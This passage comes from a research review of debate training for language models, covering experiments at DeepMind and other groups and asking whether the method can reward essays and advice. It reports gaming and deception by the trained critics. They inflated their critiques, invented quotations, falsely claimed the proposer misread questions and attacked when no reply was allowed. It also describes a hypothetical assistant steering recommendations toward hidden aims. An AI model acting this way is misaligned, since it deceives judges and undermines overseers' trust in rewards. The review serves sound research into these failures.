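which is the 45% that Kenton and colleagues report in their abstract. The percentage is less solid than the two-point gain behind it, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, since it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

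They consider the steadiness of the accuracy more important than its peak. Finding the peak requires an answer key, but a developer who trains a model to write reports sees only the judge's reward. In the single-player runs, that reward kept rising after the model had begun to get worse, so the developer would reach 72.6% only by happening to stop at the right moment. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so stopping late reduced it only slightly. On tasks with no answer key, this steadiness could matter far more than two points of accuracy.

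Debate training was steady, but it took more steps to reach its peak because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

Two simpler remedies failed. When Alice was asked to set out her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it score one at a time. The second failure is discouraging for open-ended work, where comparing two outputs is a common way to judge quality.

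Kenton and colleagues also repeated the single-player and answer-key training on a fifth of the data. The model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the model trained on the judge's reward lost less of its reward on new problems. They concluded that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. If so, persuasive habits learned on mathematics problems might transfer to essays more readily than reasoning skills would, though nobody has tested this.

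### What the critics learned

Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right. By the end he rarely did, because the reward had overridden the instructions in his usual prompt, which called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He behaved the same way with a second prompt, which told him to make the strongest case against Alice.

Some of Bob's critiques usefully pointed to steps Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues also describe Bob using bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

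Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless something restrains them. A limit of 150 words was enough to prevent this on these problems, though they acknowledge that it also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. This drawback would probably matter more on long texts, because a critic can point out an arithmetic slip in a sentence but may need a page to show that a report's argument depends on two incompatible assumptions.

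Weakening the judge led to worse behaviour. When Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdicts to under fifty words, Bob began to invent quotations and falsely claim that Alice had misread the question. They then let Alice reply before the verdict. Her replies were also full of capitals and accusations, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the stronger judge.

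In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, proposals became more accurate while hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen models on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, with a small Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training on an answer key. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. In a longer format, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

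These results come from one random seed and one data set, so they are weaker evidence than the DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, and they think this is why the researchers capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. Still, both groups saw critics turn to bluster even though they used different models and judges, so this behaviour is unlikely to be an accident of either set-up.

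A different reward might prevent this. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic trained on free-form generation is rewarded only if an outside validator confirms the flaw it names. Bluffing then earns the critic nothing, but someone has to supply the validator. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a protocol with theoretical guarantees of honesty, but the model still settled into degenerate strategies.

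### Why developers keep only the first answer

Alice can improve even while Bob bluffs and the judge makes more mistakes, because training compares her attempts with one another. A judge can be far too harsh and still rank those attempts correctly.

Suppose Alice writes four solutions to a problem, two right and two wrong. When Bob critiques them fairly, the judge gives the right ones 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average is 0.6, so if training simply subtracts the average from each score, the right solutions get +0.3 and the wrong ones −0.3. Now suppose Bob learns to bluster and the scores drop to 0.4 and 0.1. The judge is now a poor classifier, voting against correct solutions more often than for them. But the average is 0.25, so the right solutions still get +0.15 and training still favours them, though more weakly. (Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's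 scores, so the right solutions would get +1 in both cases and the signal would not weaken.) If Bob becomes so persuasive that all four solutions score zero, Alice gets no training signal. This is probably part of the reason accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

On this view, Bob's critiques test Alice's first answer, and developers have no use for them after training. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts. They want Alice's answer to withstand the strongest attack anyone can find, and they accept that some attacks will be dishonest.

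Keeping only the first answer at deployment removes Bob's text, but the model retains what it learned from playing him because it was trained in both roles. A request for open-ended text, such as a cover letter, resembles neither Alice's prompt nor Bob's, so the model might answer with Alice's care over each step or with some of Bob's emphasis and overstatement. Training a separate model for each role would avoid this problem, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it would double the memory needed. None of these researchers measured how their trained models write when they aren't debating.

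### Whether the critic has to be trained

If training the critic causes the trouble, one remedy is not to train it. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the procedure favours those that a judge scores highest. This shifts the answers in the direction that training would, but doesn't change any model's weights.

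For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. That came to more than 52,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge read each exchange and gave a probability that the solution was right. Suppose a procedure draws n of the N solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the best. The chance that it ends with the solution ranked k from the bottom is

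(k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10, so raising n acts like more training for the proposer. Applying the same formula to the critiques, with the ranking reversed, acts like more training for the critic. Researchers can adjust the two separately, which is hard in a real training run.

The main experiment used 28 questions, ten of them programming problems from LiveCodeBench and the rest grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. When the judge also saw a critique from an untrained critic, selection raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

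In one example, the candidate program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. After a mild critique that identified no error, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the case of a centre with two neighbours, giving the true average as 4 and the formula's result as 6, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. Arcadia Alignment present this as a successful counterexample, but the true average is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and three more on average to reach the second. The judge was right to reject the formula, but did so partly because of an incorrect figure.

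Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about untrained critics. In their preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the single-player baseline, and they judged it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N sampling treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that works on every question, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledge. In a long training run, Alice can learn arguments that a fixed critic always misses, and then only a critic that keeps learning can catch her. The matter is unsettled, because one finding rests on 28 questions and the details of the other are unpublished.

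In a follow-up posted beneath Arcadia Alignment's article, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a great deal, while selecting the harshest critique added little except on programming with rebuttals. Several mild reviewers might provide most of the benefit of one trained adversary with less effort, and they would not be rewarded for bluffing.

### When a critic helps the judge

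A truthful critic is useful only if the judge acts on what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this step alone, without training any models. It measures whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after reading a debate, since those labels would serve as the reward in training. The critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer.

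They measured the judge by macro-F1. The F1 score for the label "correct" combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "incorrect", so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. If 60% of answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 scores are 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.375.

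The original paper covered five pairings of debaters and judge, on programming and logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy in three of them, by 14 to 16 points, though one of those gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In June 2026 the researchers rewrote their blog post on the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They added three pairings on mathematics and now counted gains in five of the eight. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with speeches in its defence, or a full debate.

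| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
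| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The count of five compares debate with a one-sided defence, and that defence often made the judge worse. For training, it is better to compare debate with showing the judge the answer alone, as in a single-player baseline such as DeepMind's. On that comparison, debate gains more than one point in only four pairings and loses five points in the last row.

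In the original five pairings, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did some checking of its own in at least 91% of the debates it decided correctly. With gpt-oss, that rate fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one.

The first version of the blog post gives an example of each outcome. One program had to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes added up to s. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after trying the sample inputs. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, so n = 3 with s = 3 is impossible. The judge worked through that case, found a minimum of 5, and rejected the program.

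In the other example, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic identified this failure. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero with a special rule. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with high confidence.

Even the good results may depend less on the judge's checking than the checking rates indicate. Elasky and colleagues report that in the stronger Qwen pairing on programming, the judge's recall (the share of cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure how often the judge checked a critic that misled it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that human judges may cope better.

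This matters more once training begins. Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, objected in a comment that letting the critic agree makes the set-up a more elaborate grader, not an adversarial debate. If the critic agrees with good answers and disputes bad ones, a judge who copies it will often be right. But a critic rewarded with 1 − r learns to dispute everything, as Bob did, so its disagreement carries no information. The judge then has to weigh the argument itself, which the weaker judges in these experiments did badly.

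### Tasks without an answer key

All of these groups want to use debate on tasks without an answer key, and none of them claims to know that it will work. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains, plausible or flattering arguments may be "substantially harder for an LLM judge to distinguish from sound reasoning". They leave such tasks to future work, which could use a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. Elasky and colleagues write that they "do not yet know whether the same mechanism transfers to fuzzy tasks". Arcadia Alignment began with checkable problems because they think a method that fails there would almost certainly fail elsewhere. Success on mathematics still wouldn't guarantee success on essays.

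In one respect, these experiments may have made debate look weaker than it would be on prose, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the working. Elasky and colleagues found in pilot debates on mathematics that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A critic who correctly pointed out such a step pushed the judge towards the wrong verdict. Kenton and colleagues also note that once the judge has seen a flaw in the working, it may have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is still right.

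An essay has no final answer that could be right despite errors in the text, so if Bob shows that the third paragraph contradicts the first, he has found a fault in what the reader will receive. The judge can see the contradiction without deriving anything, but must decide how much it matters. On mathematics, Bob's quibbles about real and complex numbers seldom won a majority of the votes, presumably because the judge could work out that they didn't change the answer. A judge of essays can't use a calculation to decide whether a fault matters.

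## What debate's reward needs and open-ended text lacks

Debate training on mathematics relies on two features of the task: separate solutions can end in the same short answer, and a judge can check the last disputed step. Advice and stories often have neither. This is a problem for consensus debate even if the judge is reliable, because the reward formula still produces numbers for a piece of advice, but they no longer measure anything useful.

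### Scoring advice with a mathematics reward

Suppose someone asks how to tell their manager that they are leaving for another job. A model being trained with the DTE reward writes four replies, all in the required layout. The shortest has 60 tokens and recommends telling the manager in person. The longest has 480 tokens and gives the same advice, but also explains notice periods, discusses counter-offers and warns against resigning before the new offer is in writing.

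Srivastava and colleagues' method needs an answer from a debate to score these replies. Copies of the model writing advice would almost never produce identical text, so the final vote would be a tie, and the debate's answer would be whichever reply the program happened to pick. None of the four new replies would match that answer word for word, so the term worth 2 points would be zero for all of them.

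| Length in tokens | Match | Layout | Brevity | Total | Total minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.16 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 | +0.04 |
| 240 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| 480 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.13 |

The replies' rewards differ only because of length. The differences are small, but standard GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, which raises the shortest reply's advantage from +0.16 to +1.44. If one of four equally long solutions to a mathematics problem matches the debate's answer, its advantage is +1.73. Training would therefore push the model towards short advice almost as hard as it pushes towards majority answers in mathematics. The push would continue below 60 tokens, because a five-token reply in the right layout would score 0.98. The penalty for moving away from the original model would slow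 the shortening, but nothing in the reward would counter it.

The method of Samanta and colleagues has no brevity term, so it fails differently. If three copies of the model give three different replies, each reply has one vote. Suppose the program breaks the tie at random. Under GRPO, no new attempt will match the chosen text, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. Under DPO, the model learns to prefer the chosen reply to the other two, but that choice was random, so across many debates the training adds only noise.

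The program might instead look for a boxed answer, find none, and treat the three blanks as equal. All three replies would then be in the majority, and DPO would have no losing reply to compare them with. Developers could avoid this by requiring a boxed verdict, such as "in person" or "by letter". The vote would work again, but the reward would depend only on those two or three words, whatever the other 470 tokens were.

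### Replacing the exact match

Researchers have developed several ways to measure agreement between texts that are not identical. They designed these methods for independent samples, but any of them could supply the label that a debate over prose lacks.

One option is to ask a model which response agrees best with the others. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put eight responses into one prompt and asked the model that wrote them to select the most consistent. When one question called for a list, no two responses gave the same list, but the model picked the response whose items appeared most often in the others.

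This helped on free-form tasks, though modestly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, Google's PaLM 2-L gave a truthful answer 62.9% of the time when the researchers picked a response at random and 67.7% when the model picked the most consistent. A perfect selector would have reached 93.8% with the same eight responses. On summaries of government reports, the most consistent response scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with an expert's summary, against 38.5 for a random one. Asking for the most *detailed* response instead raised the score to 42.4. A plain instruction about what makes a good summary was a better guide than agreement. (The experts' summaries ran to about 500 words, so the detailed ones may have gained partly by being closer in length.)

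Chen and colleagues don't define "consistent", so a model trained on these selections would learn whatever meaning the selecting model applies. The selecting model also makes counting errors, and accuracy on school word problems fell when it had 16 responses to compare. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that the method loses accuracy on short answers, and compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists.

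With embeddings, a program can also sort responses into clusters and reward each response by the size of its cluster, as the existing method EMPO does. The reward then depends on how finely the program divides the responses, and open-ended text may have no natural dividing lines. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) applied three standard clustering methods to 2,150 metaphors about time. The methods found 42, five and four clusters. A metaphor in a large cluster under one method could be nearly alone under another.

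Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids drawing boundaries. It scores each of N responses by its average similarity to the rest and picks the highest:

s(yᵢ) = [ sum of sim(yᵢ, yₖ) over all k ≠ i ] / (N − 1)

If sim is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the most common answer wins. Majority voting is therefore a special case, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on this score in *Semantic Voting*. Each model wrote 64 translations or summaries of a text. The researchers kept the largest cluster and used DPO to train the model to prefer that cluster's most typical response to its least typical. On news summaries, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 16.4 to 20.7 on ROUGE-L, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed at 20.7. To check whether any training at all would have helped, they also trained models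 to prefer the least typical response. This nearly always left the models worse than they started, so more typical responses do tend to be better on these tasks.

But translation and summarisation are favourable cases, because the source text limits what a response can say. An unusual response has often left something out or made something up. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates need to vary relatively little.

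Stories vary more. Suppose a model writes five for the same prompt, and each is scored by its average similarity to the other four. Three are conventional and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The fourth is original and excellent, and the fifth is incoherent. These two have a similarity of 0.5 to each conventional story and 0.3 to each other. Each conventional story scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.70, while the excellent story and the incoherent one both score (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.45.

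A similarity measure with some notion of quality might tell them apart. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), an LLM judge replaces the embedding and scores each response using the other responses as references. On AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two general tests of instruction-following, this method selected better responses than judges working without references. Models trained by DPO on the selected responses generally matched that performance while generating only one answer. This is the best evidence here that a method related to majority voting can train a model on open-ended requests. But LLM judges also score both tests, and the gain doesn't come from agreement alone, because the judge applies its own standards when it compares responses.

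Agreement can also apply to parts of a text. Srivastava and colleagues extract a rationale from a debate using several rules, one of which keeps steps that at least two copies gave. A reward for prose could similarly be computed by splitting each reply into claims and scoring each claim by the share of other replies that make it.

All four replies about resigning recommend telling the manager in person. The longest makes three more claims, which appear in two, one and none of the other three replies, so its four claims earn credits of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the reward averages these credits, the longest reply gets 0.5 and the shortest, with its single claim, gets 1. If the reward adds them, the longest gets 2 and the shortest still gets 1. Averaging encourages the model to give only the safest advice, while adding encourages it to list everything the other copies might mention. The warning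 not to resign before the new offer is in writing may be the most useful sentence in any of the replies, but it earns nothing under either rule because only one reply contains it.

A rubric, or list of requirements, avoids that problem if it includes the warning. Several copies can answer yes or no to "Does the reply say to get the offer in writing?", and those answers are short enough for a vote. The vote establishes only whether a reply meets the requirements, so someone still has to decide what the requirements should be. For a story, the copies could vote on whether the ending is surprising, but the result would only reflect their shared taste.

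### When many different answers are good

Voting works on mathematics because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so solutions that agree are more likely to be correct. On open-ended requests, good answers also differ from one another, and the answers that agree are the ones the model is most likely to produce.

Models often repeat the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

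The similarity scores exaggerate the problem, because replies to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of reply pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But neither team collected human responses, so it isn't clear how much less alike people's answers would be.

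Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded what the metaphors compared time to, which is easier to interpret than a similarity score. Of 750 responses from 15 recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included comparisons to pickpockets, sculptors, glaciers and many rarer things.

Consensus training would make the river more dominant still. If each of three copies has an 80.5% chance of choosing it, the chance that at least two do so is

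0.805³ + 3 × 0.805² × 0.195 ≈ 0.90

The same arithmetic that makes a vote more accurate than a single solver on mathematics makes a cliché more common here, and DPO would then train the model to prefer the river metaphor to the pickpocket one. This is a rough illustration, since the 80.5% pools several models and some responses offered more than one metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt can increase variety, partly because the model can already produce the rarer ideas. Repeated training on majority answers would tend to remove them.

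Someone who wants one metaphor may be happy with a river. The loss is greater for someone who asks for ten, or for readers who see the same metaphor everywhere. Open-ended text also has no single quality ranking for agreement to track. When 25 people compared pairs of responses for *Artificial Hivemind*, they often disagreed about which was better.

Agreement among copies is also weak evidence because they may have learned the same answer from the same training data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. On the present evidence, agreement helps to reject bad responses when a source text constrains them, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones.

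### Whether a judge can settle an argument about prose

Judged debate at least produces a reward for any text. Kenton and colleagues argue that a model acting as judge is the only practical source of reward for tasks that no program can check. The remaining question is whether debate would improve the judge's verdicts.

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on two premises. Debaters can narrow a broad question to a statement the judge can settle, and it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They compare debate to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good but can see who has the higher score at the end of the game. Open-ended text has no final score, so the premises may hold for some criticisms of a text but not others.

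Suppose a summary states that a drug cut hospital admissions by 40%, but the figure in the trial report is 14%. Bob quotes the line from the report. Alice may answer that 40% appears in another table, and Bob may reply that this table covers only patients over 80. The judge can settle the dispute by reading the quoted lines. If Bob invents an error, Alice can refute him by quoting the report. Both premises hold, as long as the judge can check the quotations. They hold less well if Bob complains that the summary omits a side effect. The judge can see that it is missing, but must decide whether it was important enough to include.

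Now suppose Bob says that a story about a lighthouse keeper is dull because nothing happens until the third page. The judge can confirm that nothing happens until then. Alice replies that the slow opening builds tension, and Bob says that there is no tension. The facts they can establish don't decide whether the story is dull, and the opinions that would decide it are as hard to judge as the story. Bob could make the same complaint about a gripping story with a slow opening, and Alice would have just as much trouble answering him, because he hasn't told a lie that she could refute.

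Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. A debate follows one line of argument, while many judgements combine several kinds of evidence. They thought debate would work if the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition, but were unsure about other cases. The parts of a story rarely combine by addition, because their effect depends on context. For example, a joke that ruins a funeral scene might improve a dinner party scene.

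Bob could instead write a better story, just as he answered "Alaska" with "Bali" in the holiday example. The judge would then only have to say which story is better. But that reward would reflect only the judge's taste, unaided by criticism. In the DeepMind experiments, asking the judge to compare two solutions also led to faster reward hacking.

Contested advice falls between the summary and the story in how much a judge can check. Suppose someone asks whether their father should move in with them, and Alice says yes. Bob points out that the father can't climb stairs and the only spare bedroom is in the attic. The judge can check this against the request. But if Alice and Bob disagree about how to weigh a duty to a parent against a career, there may be no statement left to check.

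In such cases, Irving and colleagues would let Alice argue that the question has no confident answer. In the holiday debate, she could say that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage that outweighs the difference. This could reward advice that sets out a trade-off honestly, but also constant hedging. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to say that nobody can know. They also worry that people accept arguments that fit their existing beliefs. An LLM judge with its own leanings could train the model to give advice that reflects them.

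A request for advice may have many faultless answers, and even if the judge catches every fault, a reward for honesty doesn't determine which one the model gives. *Unexploitable search* describes how a model with aims its developers didn't intend could, over time, exploit this freedom to choose. For example, a travel assistant might recommend sensible holidays that all involve the same airline. The proposed remedy is another zero-sum game, designed so that at equilibrium the model does not exploit these choices.

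### Breaking a claim into parts

Narrowing a dispute can fail even when the question has a definite answer. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with this problem.

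In their protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the argument looks suspicious, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims without finding the flaw, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

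The drawback is that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. An argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on its conclusion. Suppose an essay's thesis requires ten independent claims all to be true. If each has a probability of 0.95, the thesis has a probability of 0.60. If each has a probability of 0.90, the figure drops to 0.35. Few readers could defend a choice between 0.95 and 0.90 for a claim about, say, a politician's motives, yet here it reverses the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgements, since an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims deserves suspicion. (Their original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

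This helps more with long factual arguments than with matters of taste. In the theory, human judgement is a function that gives one fixed answer to each question, and story readers who agree barely more often than chance do not fit that assumption.

Guan and Hou tried to train models with this protocol on the QuALITY questions about short stories. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, and larger models checked the final subclaims. The estimator learned from the squared error of its probabilities. The prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. Neither role improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative.

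A transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model shows part of the reason. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim above it, and the second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator rated every subclaim close to 50%, even though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game can favour honesty in theory even if ordinary training can't find the honest strategy. They argue that the small size of their models does not fully explain the failure. But their experiment is weak evidence about what debate teaches, because the prover hardly learned at all. During training, its outputs hardly moved any further from the original model's. In the main run, Guan and Hou updated the prover once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, or at most 20 times. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days and went no better.

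The off-topic subclaims are more relevant to prose. The models struggled to split a claim into parts that bore on it, even though these questions had known answers. Guan and Hou suggest limiting subclaims to fixed types, such as quotations that support or contradict a claim. That would work for checking the wrong percentage in the drug summary, but no set of quotations would establish that the lighthouse story is dull.

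### What results on checkable tasks can predict

Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training fails on checkable tasks, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. This is plausible when the failure lies in the judge or the training method. A judge that ignores a failing test case is unlikely to use a comment about pacing well. A model that cannot learn from noisy verdicts on right and wrong answers probably won't learn from noisier verdicts on essays either.

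But debate can fail on a checkable task because the task is hard for the critic. This probably happened in Arcadia Alignment's own results on formal proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think raised accuracy more than debate did. They suggest that these problems depend mainly on long chains of thought. They also gave their critics no private reasoning, to save money. A critic would often name several supposed flaws before it found a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt it. A critic that can't follow a proof might still notice that a summary misquotes its source. "Almost certainly" is therefore too strong for summaries, though it seems reasonable for stories, where there is less for a critic to check.

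Success with debate training on checkable tasks is weaker evidence about prose than failure would be. For debate training to work on prose, a model has to be able to learn from verdicts on debates, the criticism has to lead to a question the judge can settle, and the judge has to distinguish real faults from invented ones. Experiments on mathematics and programming test the first condition, but they make the other two unusually easy to meet, because a critic can point to a wrong step or an input that makes a program fail. Even within a single domain, Arcadia Alignment call success in selecting among sampled answers necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work.

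The experiments so far also provide little evidence about narrowing a dispute over several rounds. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit to the judge came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference, though they note that rebuttals might still matter in training. One pointed criticism may be enough to expose a wrong percentage, but a disagreement over the structure of an essay might need a longer exchange.

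Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate to reward a new kind of task, researchers test whether the critic knows better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says, the two conditions that mattered in their experiments. For factual errors in summaries, researchers could plant errors and count how many the critic finds. They couldn't be as sure of planting dullness in a story, because readers would have to agree that it was there.

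## Debate used to produce open-ended text

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model by judged debate on essays, stories or conversation. Researchers have come close by training models on text produced partly through debate, holding debates over summaries and translations without training a model, and training critics alongside writers. Most of the training studies report better text, but it is harder to tell whether debate caused the improvement, because the debate methods often also involve a stronger model writing the training text, extra attempts at each answer, or longer answers.

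### Arguing either side of a controversy

*Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) is the study that trains most directly on debates about open-ended questions. Its aim was to get models to argue whichever side of a controversy a user asked for. Vicuna, an open chat model, often failed to do this. When a user with religious objections asked for the case against mandatory organ donation, Vicuna tried to persuade the user that donation was good.

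The researchers collected 710 topics and kept 80 for testing. For each side of each topic, GPT-3.5 wrote several one-sentence arguments. One copy of GPT-3.5 then expanded an argument into a full statement, while a second copy defended the opposite side, looked for flaws and asked questions. The first copy answered and revised its statement. The debate had no judge or winner, and after two rounds the first copy wrote a final statement that drew on the whole exchange.

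Llama 2 models then learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to write that final statement directly from the topic, the side and the one-sentence argument. The 630 training topics, with two sides each and three arguments per side, provided 3,780 examples.

GPT-4 measured control of stance by reading each response, without being told which side it was supposed to take, and estimating what percentage of it supported or opposed the topic. A response passed if it kept entirely to the requested side, even if it was poorly written. Alpaca, an early and fairly weak model, passed 91% of the time, largely because it repeated the argument in the request and added little. To measure quality, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, reading each pair in both orders.

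The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did after training on different versions of the statements. The last two columns give the percentage of responses that kept to the requested side.

| Training statements | Wins, ties and losses against Vicuna | Arguing for | Arguing against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written without debate | 118, 27, 15 | 94.6 | 81.3 |
| One round of debate | 134, 19, 7 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
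| Two rounds | 135, 19, 6 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Three rounds | 135, 17, 8 | 96.7 | 96.3 |

The first row is a control because GPT-3.5 also wrote those statements, on the same topics, so neither a stronger teacher nor a larger number of examples can explain the difference. Debate helped most when the model had to argue against a topic, reducing failures from 45 in 240 to 5. The gain in quality was smaller, and nobody compared the two trained models directly with each other.

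The control doesn't separate the effect of debate from that of extra drafting, though. A debater revises its statement after each challenge, and Li, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to this repeated revision. GPT-3.5 might have done as well without debate if told to anticipate objections and revise twice.

People also checked the stance of 100 responses from Vicuna and 100 from the model trained on two rounds of debate. They found opposing content in 53 of Vicuna's and 11 of the trained model's. These figures exaggerate the difference, because each sample included every response that GPT-4 had failed, about 73 for Vicuna and 15 for the trained model. But people seem to have confirmed roughly three-quarters of GPT-4's failing verdicts for both models. The improvement in stance is therefore probably real, though people did not check the quality scores in the same way.

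This is evidence for method transfer, but on a task that suits debate unusually well. Someone who asks for one side of a controversy wants roughly what a debater produces, unlike someone who asks for a eulogy.

### The check on ordinary requests

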